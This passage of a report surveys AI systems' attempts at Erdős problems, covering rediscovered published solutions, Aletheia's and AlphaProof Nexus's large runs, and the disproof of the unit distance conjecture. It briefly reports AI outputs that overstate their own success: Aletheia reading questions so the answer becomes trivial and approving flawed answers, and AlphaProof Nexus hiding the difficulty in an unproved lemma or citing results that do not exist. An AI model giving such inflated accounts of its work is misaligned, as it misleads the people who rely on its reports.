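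Most of these gaps come from Erdős. The reviewing service Zentralblatt MATH groups his publications under headings that include graph theory, additive and multiplicative number theory, geometry, set theory, analysis and probability, as its entry for Erdös (1991), *Distances determined by n points in the plane*, shows. Bloom's list has no problem about probability itself, although random constructions appear throughout the problems' histories. It has only one in analysis, #120, and the closest it comes to set theory is #74 and #595, which involve infinite graphs.

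UC San Diego's collection sorts 170 graph problems into six subjects. The largest are Ramsey theory and extremal graph theory, with 40 problems each, and these two also dominate Bloom's graph problems. The collection has 16 problems on random graphs and counting graphs, and Bloom chose none on either subject.

Bloom's own field, arithmetic combinatorics, accounts for most of the fourteen borderline problems, which make up about a fifth of the list. That fits the bias he admits to, but his taste is hard to separate from Erdős's, since Erdős asked about Sidon sets for most of his life. Separating them would require comparing each area's share of the 652 open problems with its share of the list.

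## The obscure Erdős problems AI solved first

Between October 2025 and early February 2026, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 Erdős problems to "solved", according to Scientific American. Mostly they found already published solutions. In many other cases, a language model combined known theorems into a new or better solution, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model proved something new with little human input. Liu reports the general view that the early proofs were "low-hanging fruit".

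A problem listed as open can be easy to solve for several reasons. Someone may have published a solution that Bloom didn't know about, nobody may have tried hard to find one, or people may have tried and missed a solution that uses standard methods. Finding a published solution tests how well an AI model searches. Solving a neglected problem tests the model's mathematical ability, but doesn't show that it can solve problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

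### Ten solutions that were already in print

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney was browsing the site and thought #339 looked too straightforward to be open. He had usually found published solutions to problems like this after enough searching on Google. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference straight away. He and Sellke, who had recently gone on leave from his university to work for OpenAI, then used it to look for solutions to other problems on the site.

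*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports finding published solutions to ten problems: #223, #339, #494, #515, #621, #822, #903, #1043, #1079 and the second half of #883. It also lists ten problems with published partial progress. One of these is #829, on sums of two cubes, which Bloom later chose for the benchmark.

An OpenAI researcher then announced that GPT-5 had "solved" ten Erdős problems. Benjamin Grayzel recounts in a newsletter about doing mathematics with AI that the claim briefly went viral, and that the researcher withdrew it almost immediately when people objected. Bloom and others corrected it. GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site had only ever meant that he knew of no solution.

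### The easier half of #124

The next widely discussed case involved a real proof, but of the easier of two questions. Problem #124 is about whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of a few given bases, using each power of each base at most once. The bases are whole numbers, all at least 3, and the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

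Stefan Burr, Erdős, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Li conjectured in 1996 that you can still reach every large number without the small powers, however many are excluded. They assumed that no number above 1 divides all the bases, because if every base were even, for instance, you could never reach an odd number. They proved the conjecture only for the bases 3, 4 and 7. In papers published in 1997, Erdős asked a similar question without the condition on common divisors. According to *Open-access mathematical research insights*, which reproduces the site's entry, it is unclear whether he meant to allow the zeroth power of each base, which is always 1.

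If you allow the 1s, the proof takes only a few lines:

- Write down all powers of all the bases in increasing order. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49.
- Suppose each number in the list is at most 1 more than the sum of all those before it. Then you can make every whole number, because each new number extends the range you can already reach without leaving a gap.
- To check this for a power *x*, look at one base *d*. If *d*^*m* is its first power that is at least *x*, its smaller powers add up to (*d*^*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
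- Adding this up over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1, because the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1.

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave #124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Aristotle proved the version with the 1s, also by a simple argument. The 1996 conjecture leaves out the 1s and is much harder, since the argument above fails without them. For 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and you cannot make 5 or 6 from it. Aristotle answered a question on the site, but "AI solved #124" would wrongly suggest that it had proved the 1996 conjecture.

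### #333, which Erdős had already answered

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, began giving batches of Erdős problems to language models in December 2025. Barreto was an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price had left college after studying some mathematics. They noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier than they were.

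Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof of #333, a question about sums of sets of whole numbers. He believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully, as Quanta Magazine recounts.

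In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem #397, which Erdős posed in 1980. The problem turned out to be nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The exam is extremely hard, but the high-school students who take it solve such questions in a few hours.

### #728 and #281

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a proof of #728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. The product *a*!*b*! always divides (*a* + *b*)!, and #728 asks whether it can also divide *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)! when *a* + *b* exceeds *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*, with *a* and *b* both a sizeable fraction of *n*. Aristotle translated the proof into Lean and repaired some small errors.

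The site's wording was ambiguous, so it was unclear whether this first proof covered the version Erdős had intended. After a further exchange with GPT-5.2 Pro, Aristotle produced a proof of a stronger version on 6 January. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, had ChatGPT turn the Lean code into ordinary mathematical prose. The resulting *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes #728 as the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature.

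Tao agreed that it was a milestone but noted that people had found similar results with similar proofs. The proof works by counting how often you carry a digit when you double a number in different bases, a standard way to study the divisibility of factorials. Liu classes #728 as open but minor.

Later that month Neel Somani used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve #281, which Erdős and Graham had posed in 1980. It is about the residue classes that also appear in #7, the covering problem on Bloom's list. Suppose you have an infinite list of moduli such that, however you choose one residue class for each modulus, the classes together cover 100% of the whole numbers, in the sense that the exceptions have density zero. Do the first *k* moduli already cover at least 99%, for some *k* that works for every choice of classes? (The problem asks this for every percentage below 100.)

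Tao at first called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Then a user called KoishiChan noticed that the answer follows from two old theorems:

- An obscure theorem by Rogers states that a finite list of moduli covers the least when you choose remainder 0 for all of them. With moduli 2 and 4, for example, the multiples of 2 and 4 cover only half of all numbers. If you choose remainder 1 for the modulus 4 instead, you cover three quarters.
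- If all remainders are 0, the numbers covered are the multiples of the moduli. By assumption these make up 100% of all numbers. A theorem that Harold Davenport and Erdős published in 1936 then implies that the share covered by the first *k* moduli approaches 100% as *k* grows.

So some *k* gives 99% for remainder 0, and by Rogers's theorem the same *k* gives at least 99% for every other choice. Erdős had proved half of the solution 44 years before he posed the problem, but he apparently didn't know Rogers's theorem. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof used ergodic theory, the study of averages over long periods, and Tao confirmed that it was "rather different" from this solution.

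### Google DeepMind's run on 700 open problems

These stories do not show how often AI failed. To find out, a Google DeepMind team ran its system Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in early December 2025. Aletheia writes in ordinary mathematical language. One part of it proposes a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises, until the checker approves or the system gives up. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, give these totals:

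| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Open problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that Aletheia considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Correct under some reading of the question | 63 |
| Correct under the intended reading | 13 |
| New solutions to all or part of a problem | 4 |

More than two thirds of the 200 answers had fundamental flaws, even though Aletheia's checker had approved them. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't address the intended question, often because Aletheia had interpreted it in a way that made the answer trivial. For five of the remaining 13, Aletheia had found a published solution. One of these was #333, for which it found Erdős's answer about two weeks before Barreto posted his proof, though the team had not yet published. For four more, including #397, Aletheia had worked out a solution that people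 later found in the literature.

That left #652, #1051 and one part each of #654 and #1040. An earlier version of the results counted five new solutions instead of four. The team rated the novelty of #1051 as minor and that of the other three as negligible. It judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, so none would have met Bloom's standard for his list. The solution to #652 follows immediately from a theorem published in 1998.

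Problem #654 shows how easy these problems could be. Erdős asked whether, among any *n* points in the plane with no four on a circle, one must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample that uses only the two coordinate axes. Half of the points are on the vertical axis, at heights 9, −9, 27, −27 and so on through the powers of 3. The other half are on the horizontal axis, at positions 4, −4, 8, −8 and so on through the powers of 2.

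Each point on the vertical axis is equally far from 4 and −4, from 8 and −8, and so on. The *n*/2 points on the horizontal axis are therefore at only *n*/4 different distances from it, and its distances to all the other points take fewer than 3*n*/4 different values. The same applies to points on the horizontal axis. A circle through four of the points would cross each axis twice. By a theorem from school geometry, the product of the two heights would then equal the product of the two horizontal positions, which is impossible because a power of 3 cannot equal a power of 2.

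Feng and colleagues write that this simplicity "makes one wonder how carefully the problem was thought through". Elsewhere, Erdős also required that no three points lie on a line, which excludes the counterexample. Aletheia also attempted that version but got it wrong.

The team was surprised that so many of the solutions already existed, since mathematicians rarely duplicate each other's published results in this way. They attribute this to the solutions being so simple that nobody would notice them in a human paper. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source. They found no direct copying in Aletheia's reasoning for the four rediscovered solutions, but could not rule out that it had learned the ideas in training.

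### AlphaProof Nexus and the success rate on unselected problems

Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, including failed ones. In January 2026 it showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, and the successes were mostly on the easier problems.

Google DeepMind ran a second large test with a different system, AlphaProof Nexus, which writes its proofs in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A person supplies a statement in Lean with a gap where the proof should be. Several copies of a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, try to fill the gap, using Lean's error messages to correct their attempts. Another model compares and ranks the unfinished attempts so that later ones can build on the most promising. The copies can also send smaller steps to AlphaProof,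 an older system trained to prove theorems in Lean.

The team ran AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems in the Formal Conjectures library, and it resolved nine. Each of the nine cost a few hundred dollars, not counting the money spent on the other 344, which the team describes as a significant investment in itself. If every attempt had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success.

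The team later tested a much simpler system, with only Gemini and Lean in a loop, on the nine statements. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest. This suggests that most of the ability came from the language model. Smaller Gemini models and AlphaProof by itself solved none of the nine. But the team did not try the simple system on the 344 failures, so its overall success rate is unknown.

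In the failed attempts they examined, the system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. It sometimes relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Lean rejected both kinds of attempt because it does not accept a proof with a gap.

"Nine of 353" sounds like nine solved problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements come from seven problems:

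| Problem | What AlphaProof Nexus settled | Status according to Adamczewski and Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| #26 | A variant posed by Gérald Tenenbaum, whose disproof also answers Erdős's question | Resolved |
| #125 | The full problem | Resolved |
| #152 | The full problem | Resolved |
| #846 | The full problem | Resolved |
| #741 | Both parts, under one reading of "density" | Marked solved, but another reading remains open |
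| #12 | Two of three parts | Open |
| #138 | A variant posed by Erdős | Open |

The variant of #138 is much easier than the statement on Bloom's list, which is that van der Waerden numbers grow faster than any exponential. The variant is that the gap between consecutive van der Waerden numbers grows without limit. These numbers are known to grow exponentially, so the gaps are already large on average, and a proof only has to show that small gaps do not keep recurring.

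The success rates were 0.6% for Aletheia's new solutions and 2.5% for AlphaProof Nexus. They are not directly comparable, since one is a share of problems and the other a share of statements, some of which are parts or variants of problems. At these rates, you would expect between zero and two successes on 68 problems drawn at random from the same pools. A score of zero on Bloom's list would therefore have been little evidence that his problems were harder than average, because most of the unselected problems were already too hard for these systems.

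### Why the solved problems were easy

The table sorts the main cases by the most likely reason AI could solve them.

| Problem | Why it was easy |
|---|---|
| The ten problems of October 2025 | Someone had published a solution |
| #333 | Erdős had published a solution in 1977 |
| #397 | A nearly identical question was on an exam in 2012 |
| #281 | It follows quickly from two published theorems |
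| #124, the version with the 1s | Probably nobody had tried seriously |
| #654, as worded on the site | Probably nobody had tried seriously |
| #652 | It follows at once from a theorem of 1998 |
| #728 | A standard method was enough, and there is little sign of earlier attempts |
| #12, two parts | Standard tools were enough, although several people had worked on it |

Citing the paper is enough to show that someone had already solved a problem, but showing that nobody had tried is much harder because mathematicians seldom publish failed attempts. The solutions to #124 and #654 are so short that anyone who had spent a day on either problem would probably have solved it, which is the main evidence that nobody had tried.

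In an interview for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, Daniel Litt described open problems that have interested at least one person and that someone has, hopefully, thought about for a few hours. He expected current systems to solve some of these given something like a million attempts, and said recent results might already be examples.

Problem #12 is the strongest of these cases. Erdős and András Sárközy asked in 1970 how dense an infinite set can be if no member divides the sum of two larger members. At least three papers on the problem had appeared since 2001. AlphaProof Nexus built suitable sets from widely separated blocks, using the Chinese remainder theorem, which is taught in first courses in number theory, and known constructions of sets without three evenly spaced members. Specialists already had these tools but had not combined them this way. The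 same could be true of problems on Bloom's list, so their long histories do not guarantee that a solution needs new ideas.

Problem #125 also needed more than a routine argument. It concerns the numbers formed by adding a sum of different powers of 3 to a sum of different powers of 4, much as in #124. But the fractions for these two bases add up to only 5/6, so the short proof above does not apply. The question, open since 1996, was whether these numbers make up at least a fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, for all large *N*. AlphaProof Nexus proved that they do not, using powers of 3 that lie very close to powers of 4.

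### Autonomy and difficulty

In January 2026 Tao said that the more of the work AI had done on a solution, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. When AI worked alone, the solutions were short and mostly followed a standard technique, and people often found a very similar result in the literature. AI had also improved existing solutions, for example by extending a partial solution to the full problem. Moderately complicated new solutions came from people who worked closely with AI and relied on it for important calculations or steps. For the most difficult papers, mathematicians did most of the work in the traditional way and used AI for code, references or pictures.

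Tao thinks a selection effect partly explains why the problems AI first solved alone were easy, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. You can run an autonomous system on hundreds of obscure problems with little human effort, and the few it solves will naturally be the easiest. A mathematician who spends weeks with a model will choose a problem that seems worth the time. The early solutions therefore do not show that AI working alone can solve only easy problems. Tao estimated that current tools could solve only 1% to 2% of the open problems with minimal human help, close to the success rate in Ivanisvili and Seven's database. The pattern ended in May, when an OpenAI model disproved the famous #90.

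Tao maintains a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems, where he warns, as Bloom does, that the problems vary enormously in difficulty and that many have had little attention. People also rarely report failures, so you cannot work out a success rate from the wiki. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, similarly treats the wiki as a record of varied activity rather than a test on a fixed set of problems.

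### Why the results impressed some mathematicians anyway

Tao saw the solution of #728 as evidence of a "genuine increase in capability" over the preceding months, even though the method was not new. He was most interested in how quickly people could now write and rewrite a proof, since even one draft normally takes a mathematician a long time. Within days, several users of the site had turned the Lean code into readable text, filled in gaps and connected the result to earlier work. Tao found the text "still somewhat clunky", but after a few rounds of revision he thought it came close to the standard of a research paper.

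GPT-5.2 Pro's proof of #281 impressed him more for avoiding mistakes than for its method. The proof has to take several limits in the right order, and he thought earlier models would almost certainly have got this wrong. KoishiChan's discovery of an older solution does not affect that point.

Some of the results also led to better mathematics. Aletheia's solution to #1051 was modest, but mathematicians then worked with Aletheia and another Google model to generalise it in a research paper. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Scientific American that it was wrong to dismiss language models as search engines. He said that once or twice, a model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

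Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups were paying attention to his site.

Litt said in February 2026 that certain corners of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual AI result on the Erdős problems. Sutherland was enthusiastic about the models but noted that most Erdős problems have no wider implications and that a solution to an obscure one is rarely worth sending to a journal. Carlo Pagano, who had worked on the Aletheia project, called the Erdős problems "not great in some sense" as a test and wanted to see AI tried on problems that mathematicians already knew were of broader interest.

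## The few famous Erdős problems AI had solved

Bloom thought AI had solved three to five problems of his list's calibre by August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom name three: the unit distance problem (#90), a question about colouring with many colours (#183) and a conjecture about bipartite graphs (#146). Neither Bloom nor Epoch AI has named any others. The most likely candidates are #180, which OpenAI announced together with #146, and #1196, about sets of numbers in which no member divides another.

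### The unit distance problem (#90)

Given *n* points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points with unit spacing gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. In 1946 Erdős noticed that a grid gives more pairs if you shrink it until a more common distance, such as √65, equals 1. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each grid point away from the edge has 16 others at that distance, which makes nearly 8*n* pairs.

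The number 65 is 5 × 13, and both primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying by another such prime doubles the number of neighbours, so 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But the grid must be large enough to contain the distance, which limits the number of primes to roughly log *n*/log log *n*. Erdős's construction therefore has about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c* > 0. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that the exponent for the largest possible number of pairs also tends to 1, which is written *n*^(1+o(1)).

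Erdős also proved an upper bound of order *n*^(3/2). Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two common neighbours at distance 1. The bound then follows from the same kind of counting used for graphs without a cycle of length four. Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since.

Noga Alon writes in his and his colleagues' paper on the disproof that he thinks it is fair to say every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Most of them tried to prove the conjecture because Erdős was confident it was true. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had worked on the problem a little and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

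### The counterexample

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Sellke and Sawhney checked the result, according to Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

The counterexample generalises Erdős's grid. You can treat the grid point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Among these numbers, called Gaussian integers, 5 splits into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 into (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor of each gives, for example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*, which are two of the 16 moves of length √65. Each prime that splits this way doubles the number of choices and therefore the number of neighbours.

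Erdős kept the Gaussian integers fixed and used more and more primes. The OpenAI model kept the primes fixed and used number fields of larger and larger degree. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, a single prime, 101, is enough. It splits into one pair of factors among the Gaussian integers, but into *f* pairs in a suitable field of degree 2*f*. By using high powers of the factors, you can have *k* + 1 choices from each pair instead of two, and so (*k* + 1)^*f* choices in total. The rest of the proof turns these choices into points:

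- The factors in a large field are usually not numbers but more abstract objects called ideals. The choices fall into classes, and comparing choices within one class gives numbers of absolute value 1. If there are at most *r*^(2*f*) classes, some class contains at least (*k* + 1)^*f*/*r*^(2*f*) choices. For large *k*, this grows exponentially with *f*.
- A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich from 1964 supplies infinitely many fields that satisfy this limit on the number of classes. In the simplified proof, *r* is 510,510, the product of the primes up to 17.
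- Each number in the field has *f* complex coordinates. Take all the numbers with a certain fixed denominator whose coordinates lie in a bounded region, and plot only one coordinate in the plane. The special numbers have absolute value 1 in every coordinate, so adding one moves the plotted point by exactly one unit. Some of these moves leave the region, but a large *k* makes up for the loss.

The result is a set of at most *C*^*f* points in which the average point has at least *c*^*f* others at distance 1, where *C* and *c* > 1 do not depend on *f*. Since *c*^*f* is a fixed power of *C*^*f*, the number of pairs at distance 1 is at least *n*^(1+ε) for some fixed ε > 0, which contradicts the conjecture.

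In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, partly because *k* has to be enormous. Sawin soon raised it to 0.014, mainly by letting the primes split less completely, which makes suitable fields much easier to find. Ignoring constant factors, *n*^0.014 reaches 2 when *n*, the number of points, is around 10^21. Within a week, users of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, had proposed refinements that would give about 0.036, according to the online table *Erdős unit distance exponent*. Sawin also showed that this method cannot give an ε above about 0.243, which is short of the upper bound of 1/3.

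### Why mathematicians had missed it

Number fields were a natural way to generalise the grid, but Sawin explains in Alon and colleagues why the idea looked unpromising. Fixing any one field of this type and letting the number of points grow gives Erdős's bound again. No field looks better than another, so there seems to be no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman, then at the University of Toronto, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree grow but found the idea "very scary", since it often fails and takes a lot of time to work through.

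Bloom says a human would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, believe other number fields could help, and know the relevant theory. The model did all of this, and its recorded reasoning consists mostly of attempts to build a counterexample. At one point it suggested that a huge degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

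Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist, believes that she and her co-authors would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for it as they did studying the model's proof. But without that proof, nobody would have had a reason to bring them together. She also criticises the model's paper for not properly citing closely related work.

### Reactions to #90

Gowers at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof. He had expected a proof to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, without hesitation, and he says no earlier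 AI proof had come close to that standard.

Alon called the solution an outstanding achievement. Litt considered it the first result AI had found autonomously that was exciting in itself, not merely as a sign of what might come. In MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdős problem*, a columnist who once wrote a paper with Erdős suggests that a graduate student who had solved the problem would now be a celebrity.

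The AI proof surprised and impressed Bloom, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample, and still less when he saw that it extended Erdős's own construction. When he judges an AI proof, he asks whether it has taught us something new about the problem. His answer here was "a moderated yes". The counterexample showed that deep number theory matters much more to such problems than people had suspected, but it didn't give the field powerful new geometric tools, as a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

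Other mathematicians quickly built on the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists four papers that followed from the result, besides the disproof of the sum–product conjecture for real numbers. One is about how long a computer needs to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart.

### One-coloured triangles (#183)

In the same announcement, of 1 August 2026, OpenAI presented ten new results, two of which settled Erdős problems #183, #146 and #180. An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, found the arguments. OpenAI says finding them cost about $2,000 at its standard prices. People then prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. OpenAI calls the ten results a selection and does not say how many problems it tried, so the success rate is unknown.

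In Problem #183, every two of *N* points are joined by an edge, and each edge has one of *k* colours. If *N* is large enough, some triangle must have three edges of the same colour. Let *R*ₖ be the smallest such *N*. The first three values are 3, 6 and 17. Erdős wanted to know how fast *R*ₖ grows. According to *Multi-color Ramsey number for triangles*, he offered $250 for the limit of its *k*-th root and $100 for deciding whether that limit is finite.

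*R*ₖ grows at least exponentially, because each extra colour can double the number of points. Two copies of a colouring with no one-coloured triangle can be joined by edges of a new colour, and these edges form a bipartite graph, so they contain no triangle. For an upper bound, at least 1/*k* of the edges at any point have the same colour, and the points at their other ends can't use that colour among themselves without making a one-coloured triangle. Repeating this argument on those points shows that *R*ₖ is at most a constant times *k*!.

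Decades of work had raised the base of the exponential lower bound on *R*ₖ from 2 to only about 3.28. In *Locally bipartite subgraphs via multicolor Ramsey numbers*, Steiner (2026) calls it a well-known open problem whether *R*ₖ grows exponentially or faster. The OpenAI model proved that *R*ₖ is at least (*ck*^(1/3)/log *k*)^*k* for some *c* > 0. The *k*-th root of *R*ₖ therefore grows without limit, which answers both of Erdős's questions.

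The model's construction also joins copies of a smaller colouring, but it uses many copies, called blocks, and reuses most of the colours. Steiner (2026), in *Multicolor Ramsey numbers of odd cycles are superexponential*, explains how it works. Each block leaves out a different set of colours, and the colour of an edge between two blocks is always missing from exactly one of them. A one-coloured triangle is then impossible:

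- If its corners were in three different blocks, its colour would have to be missing from exactly one block in each pair. That cannot happen with three blocks.
- If two corners *u* and *v* were in one block and the third, *w*, in another, the colour would have to be one that the first block uses. For each colour, every point has a label, and two points joined by that colour always have different labels. The construction ensures that all points in the first block joined to *w* by that colour have the same label. So the edge between *u* and *v* has another colour.

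The hard part is finding a suitable colour for every edge between blocks. The model used a result about hat-guessing games, in which players try to guess the colour of their own hats from the hats they can see. At stage *j* of the construction, each new colour multiplies the number of points by roughly *j* instead of 2, so the number of points grows faster than exponentially.

Within days, ChatGPT extended the proof from triangles to longer odd cycles. Steiner then used the extension to prove a conjecture that Bojan Mohar and Hehui Wu made in 2018. The conjecture states that every graph with a large enough chromatic number contains a subgraph that has no short odd cycles but still has a large chromatic number. Steiner himself had the idea of connecting the two problems.

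### Bipartite graphs (#146 and #180)

Problem #146, which dates from the 1960s, is about ex(*n*;*G*), the most edges a graph with *n* vertices can have without containing a copy of *G*. Problems #713 and #714 on Bloom's list are about the same quantity. A graph is *r*-degenerate if you can remove its vertices one at a time, each with at most *r* neighbours left when you remove it. Every cycle, for example, is 2-degenerate. Erdős conjectured that ex(*n*;*G*) ≪ *n*^(2−1/*r*) for every *r*-degenerate bipartite graph *G*.

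Random graphs make the conjecture plausible. If *G* has *v* vertices, it has at most *rv* edges, since each vertex removal deletes at most *r* edges. A random graph with about *n*^(2−1/*r*) edges joins each pair of vertices with probability of order *n*^(−1/*r*), so a particular copy of *G* appears with probability at least about *n*^(−*v*). There are about *n*^*v* places for a copy, so we expect at least one. A counterexample therefore needs graphs that avoid *G* much better than random graphs do.

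In 2003 Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov proved the bound with the weaker exponent 2 − 1/(4*r*). For lower bounds, mathematicians had no general way to construct dense graphs that avoid a given bipartite graph until about ten years ago, according to *A proof of the rational exponents conjecture* (2026).

The conjecture is true for *r* = 1, where *G* has no cycles, but the OpenAI model disproved it for *r* = 2. According to Weisstein's *Erdős Degeneracy Conjecture*, the model constructed a 2-degenerate bipartite graph *G* for which ex(*n*;*G*) is at least of order *n*^(3/2+ε), for some fixed ε > 0. This graph also disproves half of Erdős's related 1981 conjecture that the bound *n*^(3/2) holds for exactly the 2-degenerate bipartite graphs.

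Problem #180, the compactness conjecture of Erdős and Miklós Simonovits, states that forbidding several graphs at once is, up to a constant factor, no more restrictive than forbidding just one of them, if you choose the right one. According to MathWorld's *Erdős-Simonovits Compactness Conjecture*, the OpenAI model found a family in which forbidding any single member allows at least about *n*^(4/3) edges, while forbidding all of them allows at most about *n*^(21/16). *Combinatorial theorems relative to sparse sets* (2026) calls the conjecture well known. Bloom may have left it out of his three examples because OpenAI published the result in the same chapter as #146.

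### A borderline case: primitive sets (#1196)

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as in {6, 10, 15}. Problem #1196, from the 1960s, concerns the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over all members *a* of such a set. The conjecture is that this sum can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to 0 as the smallest member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, a specialist in primitive sets, had proved a weaker version with about 1.4 in place of 1.

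In April 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro found a short proof using Markov chains, random processes in which each step depends only on the current position. heise online's *Creative solution* describes a process that removes prime factors from a number step by step, for example going from 60 to 30, then to 15 and 5. Each number in the sequence divides all the earlier ones, so the sequence can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of reaching the different members therefore add up to at most 1. With suitable rules for the random steps, the chance of reaching a large number *a* is close to 1/(*a* log *a*), which gives the conjectured bound.

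Tao thought the proof showed a closer connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes than anyone had explicitly pointed out before. He, Lichtman, Barreto, Price and others wrote a paper on the result in May, Quanta Magazine reports. The problem was old, an expert had published partial results, and the method interested other mathematicians. These are good reasons to count it among the "three to five", but the problem was much less famous than #90, and Bloom does not mention it.

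### Earlier work and later use

The OpenAI model had to beat an eighty-year-old construction to solve #90 and a long series of improved bounds to solve #183. For #146, it refuted a conjecture that specialists had partly proved. Other mathematicians quickly used the solutions to #90 and #183 to prove results about different questions. There was often little sign that anyone had tried the obscure problems that AI had solved, and the answers to most of them had no wider implications.

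The history of #90 makes the problem look harder than it was. Mathematicians worked on it for eighty years, but much of their effort went into trying to prove a false conjecture rather than looking for a counterexample. Some problems on Bloom's list could look harder than they are for the same reason.

AI solved all three of Bloom's examples by constructing something. None required showing that every possible object has some property, as a proof of the sunflower conjecture (#20) would. A construction could still disprove #20, so this pattern does not rule out AI solving it. Problem #1196 is an exception to the pattern, since its proof covers every primitive set.

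### Is a short proof a sign of an easy problem?

The length of a proof depends heavily on what its author can cite, which is why the Lean version of the #90 proof is much longer than the original. The simplified version by Alon and colleagues is only a few pages long, but it relies on theorems that took number theorists decades to develop.

A short proof can also be very hard to find. Litt compares #90 with two well-known problems, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, which Zeev Dvir and Hao Huang respectively solved with fairly short, clever arguments. He suggests that such problems stay open because researchers are attached to a wrong belief or don't know the field with the necessary ideas. He thinks such cases have been rare but expects AI to find more.

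Gowers and his colleagues have proposed measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, with an allowance for the time the expert then needs. For #90, he suggests three hints:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the best known construction.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the sizes of the primes bounded.

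The first hint only gives the answer to a choice between two options, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because most experts were so sure the conjecture was true. Sawin, who suggested the third hint, thought an expert might need more help even after all three. Gowers guesses that the hints would still be fairly short in total, and that Guth and Katz's work on distinct distances (#89) would have needed considerably longer ones. He admits he is "speculating wildly", and nobody has turned the proposal into a working measurement.

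By this measure, the obscure problem #654 was easy because an expert would hardly have needed a hint. Problem #1196 also has a short proof, and the hint "use a Markov chain" is short, but Lichtman had worked on the problem without finding that approach.

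## The first controlled runs and the five problems they solved

OpenAI announced its solutions to #90, #146 and #183 without giving a success rate. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most evidence about AI in mathematics has this weakness, because people announce successes but not failures and often leave out the cost and how much help the AI had. Adamczewski and Bloom cite this lecture to explain why every model attempts the same problems with the same budget and why Epoch AI reports every result.

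### The benchmark run

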